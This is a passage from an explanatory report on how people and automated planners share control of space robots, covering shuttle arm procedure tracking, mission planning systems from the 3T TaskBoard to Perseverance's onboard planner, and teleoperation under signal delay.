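| Procedure | What the tracker followed | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching to primary power | All of it | Nothing reported |
| Single drive test | About half of the joint tests | Every joint appeared to be stalled, and gaps in the data hid the rest of the test |
| Backup drive test | The switch to backup power and back | The shuttle sent too little data to follow the joint tests in between |
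| Direct drive test | The joint tests, to the end | The crew skipped two brake checks, and the tracker timed out on both before catching up |
| Hand controller test | Three axes | The tracker stopped with an error although the crew finished the test |

Bonasso and colleagues count the first four as successes, which is fair if success means keeping track of the crew's progress well enough to continue. But a flight controller would want to know that each joint had passed its test. By that standard, the tracker fully succeeded only for the switch to primary power and the joint movements in the direct drive test.

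The false reports of stalled joints occurred because the skills read a speed of zero for every joint. Each measurement from the shuttle has an identification code, and the team's codes for the joint speed sensors did not match those mission control was using. After the engineers corrected the codes later in the flight, the skills that depended on those sensors worked.

The signal dropped out several times midway through the single drive test. The tracker registered that the arm had left single-joint mode, reported this, and waited for the mode to return. When the signal came back, the tracker identified the correct mode at once, but the crew had already finished the test and started something else.

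The mode was easy to recover because it is a lasting state that the software can look up at any time. But a joint movement is over in moments and leaves no sign that the test took place. The same is true of any step that tests something rather than changing it. If the tracker had taken control of the arm at that point, its memory would have listed several joints as untested, and it would probably have tested them again. That would only waste time here, but repeating a step could do damage in a procedure that, say, releases a fixed amount of fluid.

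Lasting states helped in other parts of the flight. Before some of the tests, the crew had to move the arm to a set position one joint at a time, and the engineers wrote a RAP to track these moves. The RAP issued prompts in a fixed order, but the crew could not hear them. For the shorter movements, the joint had often reached its new position before the RAP prompted for it, and the RAP went on to the next joint. In one case, the arm reached its final position after two of the four moves in the RAP's sequence, so the goal test succeeded and the RAP ended.

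The team also wrote a new RAP in a few days to follow the arm while the crew moved the satellites with the hand controllers. It worked for all three satellite operations that they tracked. The RAP reported that the speed sensors on two joints were reading low, and the engineers confirmed from a separate display that the readings were below the speeds the crew had commanded. This is the best evidence from the flight that the tracker could detect a real irregularity in the arm as well as follow a checklist.

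### Why the hand controller test failed

In the hand controller test, the crew push the controllers along each axis to see whether they produce the right signals, while the arm stays still. Because the crew didn't have to wait for a heavy arm to move, they went from one axis to the next five to ten times faster than in the joint tests. They also held each position for less time than the written procedure required.

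The tracker could not keep up because it returned to the sequencer after each axis. The event reported a movement, the RAP recorded it, and the sequencer then had to restart the step and re-enable the event to detect the next movement. A quick push could end before the event was re-enabled. After three axes, the RAP detected no further progress and stopped with an error.

An autonomous arm would not have caused this problem. The robot moves a joint only after the RAP commands it to, and the RAP enables the event at the same time as the movement, so the software is always ready for the result. A person does not wait for the RAP, so replacing the robot's command with a message also removes the guarantee that nothing happens until the software is monitoring for it.

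Bonasso and colleagues concluded that they had put the monitoring too high in the architecture. They considered moving it down into a single event skill that would watch all the axes and report to the sequencer only when all had passed or one had a problem. Skills run much faster than RAPs, and Firby had already recommended in 1993 that skills detect brief conditions. The hand controller test also shows that the programmer needs to consider how fast a person might do the step, because a person can be much faster than the robot or the official procedure.

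The team tried the test again on STS-82 in February 1997, and this time the tracker followed the test to the end. But this crew also kept closer to the official procedure, and the paper describes the redesign only as something the team was considering. The second flight therefore shows that the original timing could work with a crew that followed the written instructions, but not that moving the monitoring to the skill layer would have fixed the problem on STS-80.

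The two flights are good evidence that software written to supervise a robot can also follow experienced people through a task, even when they skip steps or data is lost. The flights did not test handover. The crew controlled the arm throughout, nobody on board changed a level of autonomy or answered a question, and the tracker never had to continue a task that a person had left half finished. Nobody made deliberate mistakes to test how many the tracker would catch.

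The team came closest to a test with astronauts later in the spring of 1997, when it used the simulator to show astronauts trained on the arm how the software handled checkouts, payloads and faults at all three levels of autonomy. Dorais and colleagues, who describe the demonstration, say the astronauts' general reaction was positive but report no measurements. The shuttle would not be able to operate the arm autonomously for some time, so the crew asked the team to develop the teleoperation interface first. *Using the 3T architecture for tracking Shuttle RMS procedures* (Bonasso, Kerri and colleagues, 1998) accordingly describes an assistant that monitors people, and leaves more autonomous operation for the future.

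### When human steps are cheap to add

Bonasso and colleagues argue that 3T accommodates people easily because its designers began by assuming full autonomy. A robot working alone has to find out whether each action succeeded, so its programmers must write goal tests and events for every step. These are already in place when a person wants to do the step instead. The joint test supports the argument well, since the human version needed only one more method and a check of the setting.

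The shuttle arm was an easy case, though. It already sent the ground its switch positions, joint angles and joint speeds, and the team had a working simulator and a mature version of 3T. The five staff months also cover the whole tracker, not just the human steps.

Adding a human step takes little work only if the robot's sensors can detect what the person does. When the shuttle switched to backup power and sent less data, the tracker could no longer follow the joint tests, even though the RAPs and the crew's task were much the same as before. Life support systems have this problem more often. Dorais and colleagues explain that some of these systems lack sensors that are sensitive and reliable enough, so people have to take samples by hand. In the 1997 chamber test at Johnson Space Center, the control software prompted engineers to supply laboratory results that it could not measure.

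Sometimes another sensor can supply the missing information. Kortenkamp and colleagues give the example of a device whose electrical on-off control has been disabled, so a person has to throw a switch by hand. The robot no longer gets the usual electrical signal, but it may be able to watch the switch with a camera, much as the TaskBoard's camera checked for the blanket. These solutions work, but programmers have to develop and test new vision software for them, which takes much more effort than adding one method to a RAP.

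Even the right sensor may also fail to detect a step done in a person's own way. In Firby's example of the cup, a RAP that expects a signal from the palm would miss a good grasp by the rim. People often do a step differently from the robot, and that is sometimes the reason for asking them. Checking the result, such as whether the cup has left the table, is therefore safer than checking the movement. Equipment tests are harder to check this way because the movement is the only thing to check.

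If no sensor can verify that a step is complete, the software can ask the person to confirm it, as Schreckenghost and colleagues' software did for manual steps. This takes very little programming, but it removes the independent check, since a person who has thrown the wrong switch without realizing it will still confirm the step.

Even a correct confirmation covers only the step the RAP was waiting for. Firby warned that unexpected events would always go unnoticed unless they directly affected the tasks in progress. A robot has a record of the commands it sends its own gripper, but a person may use the other arm by mistake, as in one of the StationWorld examples, or move a tool out of the way without thinking about it. When Kortenkamp and colleagues first tried traded control, they found that while designing each RAP they had to work out which human steps might leave the robot's memory of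 the world wrong, and add sensing to check for those changes.

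## Advising, editing or replacing the planner

At the top layer, a person decides which tasks belong in the plan, when each one happens and who does it. The person usually has more time to think than at the lower layers, but one change can affect the rest of the plan. If an operator moves the TaskBoard's battery change to the afternoon, the blanket and cover have to come off before then, and the person who removes the blanket may be busy.

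### Changing a plan on the TaskBoard

When a TaskBoard user changes an agent or a time in the schedule and clicks "Replan," the planner treats the changes as new constraints and builds another plan around them, so the user does not have to repair the rest of the schedule. Kortenkamp and colleagues call this a form of mixed-initiative planning, in which the user influences the plan but the system creates it and ensures that it breaks no hard constraints. They wanted astronauts to be able to adapt the schedule to their own knowledge and preferences, while the safety precautions for a hazardous environment stayed fixed in the code.

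The planner's definition of the crystal task limits what a user could change. The task needs one robot and one human, and the bay must already be open. The robot must hold up a crystal while the human inspects it on a display. A user could move the inspection to another time, and the planner would have to move the robot's part with it. But no valid plan could give the inspection to the robot or schedule it while the cover was still on. Such constraints protect only against problems that the programmers thought of. For example, the definition would still let a user schedule the inspection at the end of the expert's 12-hour shift.

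Kortenkamp and colleagues also wanted users to be able to interrupt the planner during execution, although the editing interface they describe was for use before any task started. The planner would then replan and accommodate the user's wishes as far as possible. This leaves open what happens when the planner can't satisfy a wish. If it drops the wish without notifying the user, the user may press "Go" thinking the plan includes it.

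### Goals, advice, edits and handwritten plans

There are several ways to influence a plan, and they leave the planner with different amounts of work:

| What the person gives | Example for the TaskBoard | What the planner still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | Change the battery and inspect the crystals | The steps, their order, the times and the agents |
| Advice | Keep people's work to a minimum before noon | The same things, following the advice where possible |
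| Edits | Move the inspection to 2 p.m. | Whatever the person did not change |
| A handwritten plan | A full list of steps, times and agents | Nothing, though it may still check the plan for errors |

Karen Myers of SRI International developed the idea of an advisable planner in the 1990s. She distinguished advice about which goals and actions to include, advice about how to accomplish them, and advice about the plan as a whole, such as a limit on its cost. On the TaskBoard, a user might ask the planner to include the maintenance bolts in the job, have the robot do all the lifting, and keep the whole plan under two hours.

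A person can give advice without understanding the plan in detail, or before a plan exists, and one sentence of advice can affect many steps. But the planner can follow "avoid risky methods" only if somebody has already labeled its methods by risk, so programmers have to build the vocabulary for advice before anyone can use it. Pieces of advice can also conflict. If the robot lifts slowly, it may not be able to do all the lifting and still finish in two hours. Myers later worked on finding plans that satisfy as much of the advice as possible, which is sensible as long as the user learns which advice the planner didn't follow.

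The TaskBoard's "Replan" button falls between editing and advising. The user changes a line in the schedule, and the planner uses that change as a requirement when it makes a new plan. This is safer than editing a finished plan directly, because the planner applies its rules again each time.

### The 1997 life-support test

3T's planner had a longer trial in the fall of 1997, during the 91-day crewed chamber test at Johnson Space Center. Plants in a separate chamber turned carbon dioxide from the crew's breath and from a waste incinerator into oxygen. 3T ran around the clock for 73 days, controlling how both gases moved among the two chambers, the storage tanks and an airlock connected to the incinerator.

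The planner was useful here because activities competed for the same resources. The crew and the incinerator both used oxygen, and incineration, planting and harvesting all used the airlock. The planner scheduled the airlock and chose strategies for storing and using oxygen. The sequencer then kept gas concentrations at the right levels and handled alarms.

A person could replace any of the three tiers. Dorais and colleagues explain that either an engineer or the planner could choose the control strategy, and either an engineer or the sequencer could order the individual actions. An engineer could also turn off automatic control of one gas, redirect the flow manually to try something new, and turn automatic control back on. The manual commands still went through the control software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. This design also helped the team build the system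 from the bottom up, since each tier could work before the one above it was ready.

In earlier tests, engineers spent at least 16 hours a day, or 112 hours a week, at the life-support workstation. Under 3T, gas transfer took about 18 to 20 hours a week. This included 6 to 8 hours of weekly shift work, 6 hours for each incineration (every four days) and 3 hours for each harvest (every 16 to 20 days). Incineration took more than half of the total time under 3T.

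These figures don't show how much time automatic control saved. The 112 hours covered the whole life-support workstation, while the 18 to 20 covered only gas transfer. The team built the gas transfer system for this test, because the crew and plants were in separate chambers, so there was no earlier record of people running it by hand. The engineers may also have become more efficient with practice. A proper experiment would have switched between manual and automatic control of the same equipment in random order over several weeks, and compared the engineers' hours and how well the gas levels stayed within limits.

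The test is evidence that a planner could run for weeks alongside people who sometimes took over. The value of being able to replace each tier remains unclear, because Dorais and colleagues don't report how often anyone did so. Even for this limited job, Kortenkamp and colleagues found that the planner's schedule needed more detail and more exact control of when activities started and stopped.

They also wanted future crews to be able to play "what-if" games, comparing hypothetical plans while the current one kept running. For instance, a crew member might ask what would happen to the oxygen supply if the crew planted less wheat and more rice. This would help people give good advice, because they could see the consequences before committing to a crop that takes months to grow.

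### Four ways to command Deep Space 1

NASA's other main autonomous control system at the time, Remote Agent, flew on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. One component stored the mission's long-term goals and reserved resources such as fuel for later. A planner turned the goals for the next period into a schedule, and an executive carried it out. A fourth component used a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults and suggest repairs.

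Dorais and colleagues list four ways of commanding the spacecraft, which gradually move the planning from the ground to the spacecraft:

1. People on the ground write a traditional sequence of commands, and the spacecraft follows it.
2. People send a sequence with conditions in it, and the software repairs faults as needed while carrying it out.
3. The spacecraft follows its own plan while also executing commands from the ground.
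4. The spacecraft makes its own plans as needed, with no involvement from the ground.

The third mode gives people a lot of flexibility but is the most likely to cause confusion. For example, a camera turned on by a ground command might use power that the onboard plan had reserved for something else.

Before launch, the team intended Remote Agent to control the spacecraft for one period of 12 hours and another of six days, but the experiment in May 1999 was shorter. It began on May 17, and Remote Agent planned on board and handled a simulated fault in which a camera would not turn off. The next morning, the ion engine kept thrusting after the plan called for it to stop. A timing error that had not shown up in ground tests had left two parts of the executive waiting for each other. Engineers stopped the experiment, found the cause and judged that the error was very unlikely to happen again.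 They then prepared a new six-hour scenario, which ran on May 21 and completed the remaining objectives.

*Crew-Centered Operations* (Korsmeyer, Clancy and colleagues) lists the experiment, which met its goals, among NASA's successes in autonomy. The experiment also gives a good reason to keep the first mode available. The plan was fine, so nobody could have fixed the problem by editing it or giving the planner better advice. The engineers needed a way to stop the software and command the spacecraft without it.

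### Repairing plans for the 2004 Mars rovers

For Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004, NASA kept the planner on Earth so people could fix its plans before sending anything to the rovers. The software, called MAPGEN, combined an existing planning tool from JPL with an automated planner from NASA's Ames Research Center.

Scientists often asked for more activities than a rover had the time or energy to do in a day. An operator could have MAPGEN fit all the requests into a plan, or only a few, or could drag activities along a timeline by hand. When the operator moved one activity, the planner shifted others to keep to the rules. For example, if an instrument had to warm up before taking a measurement, moving the measurement could move the warm-up too. This was much like pressing "Replan" on the TaskBoard after every edit, except that MAPGEN tried to change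 the existing plan as little as possible.

John Bresina and his colleagues at Ames, who worked on the planner, found that operators tended to add activities a few at a time instead of having it plan the whole day at once. A complete plan generated in one step was hard to understand, and the software was poor at explaining why it could not fit an activity in. Building the plan gradually helped the operators understand it and see which addition had caused a problem. People who have to approve a software agent's long plan may have the same difficulty.

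### Planning for Perseverance

The Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, now does some of its planning on board. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that rover operators traditionally used conservative models to decide in advance when each activity had to run. According to JPL slides (2024), operators usually overestimated what an activity would need and added a margin, so some of the rover's time and energy went unused.

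The Perseverance rover switched to its On Board Planner on October 5, 2023. The planner uses the rover's energy state, the amount of data it is holding and the range of times an activity might take. It reschedules when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, or when one ends sufficiently early or late, among other triggers (JPL, 2025). *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had covered more than 700 Martian days and executed over 12,000 activities, revising its schedule an average of 16 times a day. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. Science productivity has risen by more than 10%, according to *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (*Aerospace America*, 2026).

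As a result, people on Earth, who used to approve a timetable, now approve a set of activities and limits that could lead to many different timetables. They also need to know something about how the planner searches. To save computing time, it does not reconsider an activity once it has placed it. Suppose the rover has 10 units of energy left for a drill test that needs 6 units and two sets of images that need 5 each. If the planner places the drill test first, neither set of images fits, but if it starts with the images, both sets fit and the drill test doesn't. According to the JPL slides, the ground team needs to be aware of the search order on certain days. Users of an ideal advisable planner would not need this knowledge.

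Routes are a separate planning problem. Because Mars is too far away to steer a rover by joystick, human drivers plot waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, and the rover can often choose its own path between them. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the roughly 42 kilometers the rover had driven by December 11, 2025. It drove about 75% of that distance in its standard autonomous mode, avoiding both the obstacles it detected and the "keep-out zones" that people had marked. The paper's text gives a figure of over 90% for autonomous driving, which the breakdown does not support. Keep-out zones are a simple and effective way to instruct the rover, since they rule out the places people are worried about and let it choose its path elsewhere.

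The Perseverance rover first followed waypoints plotted by a generative model on December 8 and 10, 2025. According to NASA, JPL engineers worked with the AI company Anthropic to have its Claude models analyze orbital images and terrain slope data. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a continuous path with waypoints. The engineers then ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second.

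NASA's announcement emphasizes that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but people did change it afterward. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model built the path from ten-meter segments, then criticized and revised its own work. The rover drivers reviewed the result and made only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, they split the route more precisely because ground-level images, which the model had not seen, gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides.

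That edit is a good example of what a human reviewer can add, because the drivers had information the planner lacked and knew which part of the route it affected. A simulation alone may miss this kind of problem because it can predict only the hazards in its terrain data. The engineers estimate that using the model would halve route-planning time, but two drives are too few to test that estimate or to show how often a reviewer would miss a bad waypoint.

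People sometimes need to override a safety rule as well as a route. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its visual odometry, which measures movement by comparing images, kept failing and stopped two drives. For the next drive, on December 3, the rover's human planners turned off the usual protection and wrote their own sequence, which required a successful measurement only once every 20 meters. This was reasonable because the ground was firm and the rover's designers had determined that it could free itself even after 20 meters of driving without moving forward. The TaskBoard's planner has fixed constraints and would not have allowed such an exception. Fixed rules are safer when users are in a hurry or don't know why a rule exists, but a mission that lasts for years will probably need some way for experts to suspend one.

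### Explaining intent to a planner

All of these planners need to know what people want, but people often don't fully know that at the start. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who worked on operations for Curiosity, Perseverance or both. Scientists typically began with rough ideas of what they might observe and what resources they would have. They worked out what they wanted by discussing and comparing possible plans, among themselves and with engineers, as new data came in from the rover. Chan and colleagues contrast this with a common assumption in automated planning research that people can state their intent perfectly beforehand.

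People convey some of their intent through the reasons they give each other. One operator described telling colleagues that an observation was a high priority because "we're going to need this to make a decision tomorrow morning." A planner that receives only the priority might postpone the observation by a day to make room for something else, which would make it useless. Somebody could add a deadline, but only if they realized the planner needed one. A human colleague who had heard the reason would infer the deadline without being told.

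For a follow-up study, *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed Perseverance's operations team for five Martian days and recorded exchanges involving about 45 people. One of the 19 behaviors they identified, "intent translator," is explaining the motivation behind a decision, whether to others or to oneself. This fits the earlier finding that people discover what they want partly by discussing it.

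Both studies were of conversations between people, observed about two years into the mission, probably before the On Board Planner took over. Still, they make a good case for planners that let people revise their requests repeatedly, as the TaskBoard and MAPGEN did. An onboard planner makes this harder because, although the team can discuss and revise the plan freely before sending it, the rover may then reschedule many times before anyone on Earth can respond. The team therefore has to decide in advance what the rover should give up if the day doesn't go as expected.

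## Signal delay and the choice of layer to command

Perseverance reschedules its own day partly because a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Mars and return. Delay causes the most trouble at the lowest layer. Someone steering an arm needs to see the result of each small movement before making the next, while someone who has sent a list of goals can wait until evening for the results. Engineers therefore often choose a higher layer to command when the delay is longer. This rule is a useful first guess, but the underlying problem is that delay limits how often a person can check the robot's work, and moving up a layer is only one way to manage with fewer checks.

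### Moving and waiting

In the 1960s, William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied delay with a simple manipulator that could move in two directions and grasp. In one early experiment, people used a system of this kind to pick up a small block with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965) reported in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, waited to see its result, and then made the next one. An operator who steers continuously instead keeps correcting an error that an earlier movement has already fixed, and so overshoots.

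Operators did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a delayed task would take from data collected without a delay. If a task needs n corrective moves, each lasting m seconds, and the round-trip delay is d seconds, the total time is approximately

T = n(m + d)

The undelayed task takes n·m seconds, so the delay adds n·d. For a task with 20 moves of 3 seconds each:

- With no delay, it takes 20 × 3 = 60 seconds.
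- With the 2.6 seconds a signal needs to reach the Moon and return, it takes 20 × 5.6 = 112 seconds.
- With a Martian delay of 40 minutes, it takes 20 × 2,403 = 48,060 seconds, or over 13 hours.

Delays on real links are longer than light's travel time alone. Jetter, Raule and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*, put the typical delay between the Earth and the Moon at 5 to 14 seconds. At that delay, the lunar version of the task would take 160 to 340 seconds.

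*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested whether Ferrell's result held for a more capable arm that copied the operator's hand movements in six degrees of freedom. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials with and without a 3.5-second delay in the camera picture. Without being told how to cope with the delay, all three made a move, then waited to see its result before moving again. Their completion times rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found.

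The delay most affected the parts of the task that required the most precision. Students carried a block across the table in large, careless movements, then needed many small ones to line it up. They also had trouble holding still for 3.5 seconds, since breathing alone could move the control enough to spoil an alignment. Black had switched off force feedback, and students sometimes pressed the gripper into the table so hard that it could not move sideways. They might not notice for several cycles of moving and waiting.

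The formula leaves out such mistakes and assumes that nothing important happens during a wait. That is reasonable for a block on a table but not for a drifting satellite. In the telesurgery study *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, participants who could set their own pace began to alternate between moving and pausing at delays beyond about 1.5 seconds, which made them slower but kept them accurate. When the researchers imposed a pace that kept participants from pausing, errors kept growing beyond that delay and some participants ran out of time.

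### Why force feedback can become unstable

Unlike a delayed picture, which may mislead the operator, a delayed force physically moves their hand. Suppose an operator pushes a tool against a panel, and the hand controller pushes back with the contact force. The operator's hand would rest 10 millimeters beyond the panel's surface if nothing resisted it, and each newton of force moves it back 1 millimeter. The panel pushes back with 1.5 newtons for every millimeter the tool presses in. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the mass of the hand and the arm.

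Without a delay, the hand settles at the depth x where the two effects balance:

x = 10 − 1.5x, so x = 4 millimeters

With a delay, the operator feels no force at first, so the hand goes to 10 millimeters. One round trip later, a force of 15 newtons arrives and pushes the hand back to −5 millimeters, so the tool leaves the panel. After another round trip, the operator again feels no force and moves forward to 10 millimeters. The tool keeps hitting the panel and never settles at 4 millimeters.

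A softer panel that returned 0.5 newtons per millimeter would not cause this problem. The hand would go to 10 millimeters, then 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and settle near 6.7. In this simple model, the contact is stable only if the hand's yield multiplied by the panel's stiffness is less than 1. Real hands and arms have mass and friction, which smooth out fast changes, so they can tolerate a very short delay even against a stiff surface.

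The motors supply the energy for the repeated impacts. Engineers call a system passive if it never gives out more energy than it has taken in or had stored at the start. Passivity-based control uses this as a safety condition. In one version, time-domain passivity control, the software multiplies force by velocity in each control cycle to find how much energy is entering or leaving, and keeps a running total. If more has left than entered, the software adds damping, a force that opposes the movement, until it has removed the excess.

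This keeps the arm stable but makes the forces the operator feels less accurate. To remove 0.001 joules within a millisecond from a hand moving at 0.1 meters per second, the controller has to resist with 10 newtons. The operator feels this force even if the tool is touching nothing. Passivity also does not shorten the delay. In slides about controlling a robot from orbit with force feedback and a 3-second delay, Leidner (2023) notes that preserving passivity avoids instability but that such delays still put a high cognitive load on the operator.

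The other solution is to keep the force loop at the robot, where there is almost no delay. Szakaly and colleagues' operators inserted a peg this way, using a yielding arm. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) lists switching to this kind of local control on contact as an option for supervisory control. The operator loses some sense of touch, but this is usually worthwhile when the sensation would arrive seconds late.

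### Remedies from motion commands to goals

An operator who wants to keep steering can use a predictive display. *Review of Teleoperator Research* describes one that draws the arm as a line figure on top of the delayed video. The operator's control signals go to both the real arm and a computer model of it, so the figure moves at once and the video shows the movement later. The operator can line up the figure with a target without stopping after every movement. Noyes and Sheridan reported in 1984 that such a display cut the time for simple manipulation tasks by more than 70%.

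The accuracy of a predictive display depends on its model. The display can predict an arm's movement through empty space very well, but it will not show that a peg has jammed or that someone measured the hole's position wrongly. Predictive displays therefore work best until contact, after which local force control can take over.

A sequencer at the robot's end removes more of the waiting. The person sends a short command such as "remove the bolt," and the sequencer checks each step on the spot. The total time becomes

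T = n·m + w·d

where w is the number of times the person has to wait for a report. If the 20-move task runs as one routine on Mars and everything works, w is 1, and the task takes about 41 minutes instead of 13 hours.

If each of the 20 moves has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95^20, or 36%. Software that can't detect a failure may carry on with the remaining moves after the robot drops the bolt. Software that stops when a move fails and requests help will stop about once on average, so the person waits about twice and the task takes less than an hour and a half. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the robot detecting whether each step has worked, which is what the goal tests and events in a RAP are for.

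The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's local-remote design was a response to delay at this level. Hayati and Venkataraman considered sending the operator into orbit with the robot, which would remove the delay but be expensive and limit working time. They instead split the system between the operator's site and the robot's. Their general design could combine human and automatic commands both when generating a movement and in the servo loop that carried it out. For delayed links, they removed the combination in the servo loop, since it might not be practical with a delay, and combined commands only when generating the movement, entirely at the robot's site.

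At the planner level, the person sends a goal and the robot works out the steps. Whitney (1968), in *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, represented a task as a set of possible states of the arm and objects, so that a computer could search for a sequence of actions from the current state to the desired one. The operator then waits only for the outcome, but the robot needs a task model good enough to plan with and sensors that can track the task's progress.

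### ROTEX and ETS-VII

ROTEX, a small German robot arm, flew inside a laboratory module on the space shuttle Columbia in 1993. Operators on the ground worked with a delay of about 5 to 7 seconds. Before the flight, Hirzinger, Heindl and Landzettel (1989) had argued that predictive 3D graphics seemed to be the only way to cope with delays of several seconds. Their concept used models of the robot, moving objects and the delay, and updated these models with sensor data from the spacecraft.

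During the mission, the arm assembled a small truss, disconnected and reconnected a plug, and caught a free-floating object. Some of the work used tele-sensor programming. An operator demonstrated a task in a simulation that included the expected sensor readings, and the real arm used its own sensors to correct for differences from the simulation.

Catching the object is the most impressive result, because moving and waiting could not have worked. The object would have drifted away during each wait. Computers on the ground estimated its motion from the delayed pictures and predicted where it would be when the command arrived. They could predict this because a floating object moves predictably if nothing touches it. The method would be much less reliable for catching something a person was holding.

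Japan's ETS-VII satellite, launched in 1997, carried a two-meter arm that operators on the ground controlled through a relay satellite. They could send short commands and preview movements on a simulator. Their tasks included exchanging a replaceable unit like those a servicing robot might handle.

ETS-VII also produced good evidence against setting an absolute limit on the delay at which force feedback can be used. Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues (2004) coupled a hand controller on the ground directly to the arm, with a delay of about 7 seconds. Operators traced a slope and put a peg in a hole, and feeling the force by hand helped them despite the delay. They had to move slowly, and the tasks were simple and the setting well known, so the experiment shows that direct control was possible but not that it was the best choice.

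### Commanding robots from a space station

One way to avoid a Martian delay is to put the operator in orbit around Mars. Space agencies have tested this idea by having astronauts on the International Space Station command robots on Earth. Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues (2019), in *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*, review the earlier experiments, which differed in their delays and in what the astronauts sent:

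| Experiment | Delay | What the astronaut sent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avatar-EXPLORE (2009) | No live control | Files of commands for a rover | Six command sequences in three hours |
| Surface Telerobotics (2013) | Up to 0.75 seconds | Task sequences and individual commands for a rover | Surveyed a site, deployed a simulated radio telescope and inspected it |
| METERON Interact (2015) | About 0.8 seconds | Arm movements with force feedback | Put a peg in a hole with a clearance of less than a millimeter |
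| Kontur-2 (2015–2017) | Under 0.03 seconds | Joystick movements with force feedback | Completed contact tasks with unfamiliar objects |

*Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that in the 2013 experiment, NASA's K10 rover was in use more than half the time, the astronauts' workload stayed low and every intervention by the crew succeeded. Three astronauts each operated the rover for about two hours. The experiment did not compare supervisory commands with joystick driving, so it shows that supervisory control worked well but not how much better it was.

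METERON SUPVIS Justin, run by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency (ESA), tested task-level commands for a humanoid called Rollin' Justin. The robot worked in a mock Martian solar farm near Munich. An astronaut watched live video on a tablet, with outlines around the objects the robot recognized. When the astronaut selected an object, the tablet showed a short list of actions, and the robot planned and carried out the one the astronaut chose. Mission control removed commands from the list that the current task did not need.

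At this level, a delay of about 0.8 seconds hardly matters because no control loop passes through the astronaut. Schmaus and colleagues explain that the robot can stay safe even if the signal drops out. In August 2017, three astronauts used the system to inspect equipment and operate switches. Leidner (2017) reports that conditions were challenging at the start of that session but improved from the second set of tasks onward. In the second session, in March 2018, Scott Tingle had the robot turn and clean solar panels. The four astronauts completed all the scenarios, including some they had not practiced. *Knowledge driven orbit-to-ground teleoperation of a robot coworker* covers the second session and a third, which added assembly tasks.

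The astronauts' comments may be more informative than their success rate, since mission control helped by narrowing their choices. All four wanted additional commands at both higher and lower levels. A command covering a whole mission would save time, and direct control of the arm or hand would help when the robot got stuck. Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon* reports that an astronaut in a later experiment, Analog-1, which included force-feedback control of a rover's arm, wanted the robot to do more by itself. The delay was under a second in both experiments, but the astronauts wanted different changes because the two systems lacked different capabilities.

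Surface Avatar, which ran from 2022 to 2025, gave astronauts both kinds of control. Bauer, Köpken and colleagues (2025), in *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin’ Justin*, describe a round-trip delay of about 0.8 seconds and a link carrying 4 megabits per second in each direction. They used a different remedy for each kind of movement:

- For driving, the astronaut moved a virtual robot on the screen, which responded immediately, and the real one followed. Rollin' Justin also used its own cameras to avoid collisions.
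- For the arm, time-domain passivity control kept the force feedback stable.
- For the hand, the software locked the fingers if the robot was holding something when the astronaut took over the arm. The astronaut had to unlock them before letting go, which reduced the risk of dropping an object.

An astronaut could switch from steering to a task-level command at any time, but the robot ignored steering commands until it had finished its current action. This prevented two sources from commanding the arm at once, but it also meant that an astronaut who saw a grasp going slightly wrong couldn't nudge the hand into place.

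The sessions became more demanding over time. In July 2023, Frank Rubio supervised three robots as they removed a seismometer from a lander. *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team* (2023) says he worked mostly by pointing and clicking and took direct control when needed. The final session, on July 24, 2025, involved four robots and lasted two and a half hours. ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* reports that the robot dog Spot searched for sample containers by itself while Jonny Kim used both direct control and preset commands to have Rollin' Justin carry them to a lander. When Spot missed a container, its software detected the failed grasp and tried again, so correcting the mistake required no signal round trip and none of Kim's attention.

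The team had also deliberately jammed a leg on a smaller walking robot, Bert. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) explains that Kim had Bert try different gaits and rated them until it could walk on three legs. He then steered it through a cave with a joystick, using the view from its cameras. Kim therefore moved between nearly the highest and lowest levels of command in one session, while the signal delay stayed the same.

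Kim completed all the tasks, including the optional ones, and Bauer and colleagues report the same for the six earlier sessions. But these were demonstrations with a large team of engineers nearby, and nobody repeated the tasks at different delays or with only one type of command. The operators also had help getting used to the delay. According to ESA's *A robotic real time strategy game in space* (2025), each session began with an engineer shaking the robot's hand while the astronaut in orbit felt the movement, with a signal delay of 850 milliseconds.

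### Does a longer delay call for a higher layer?

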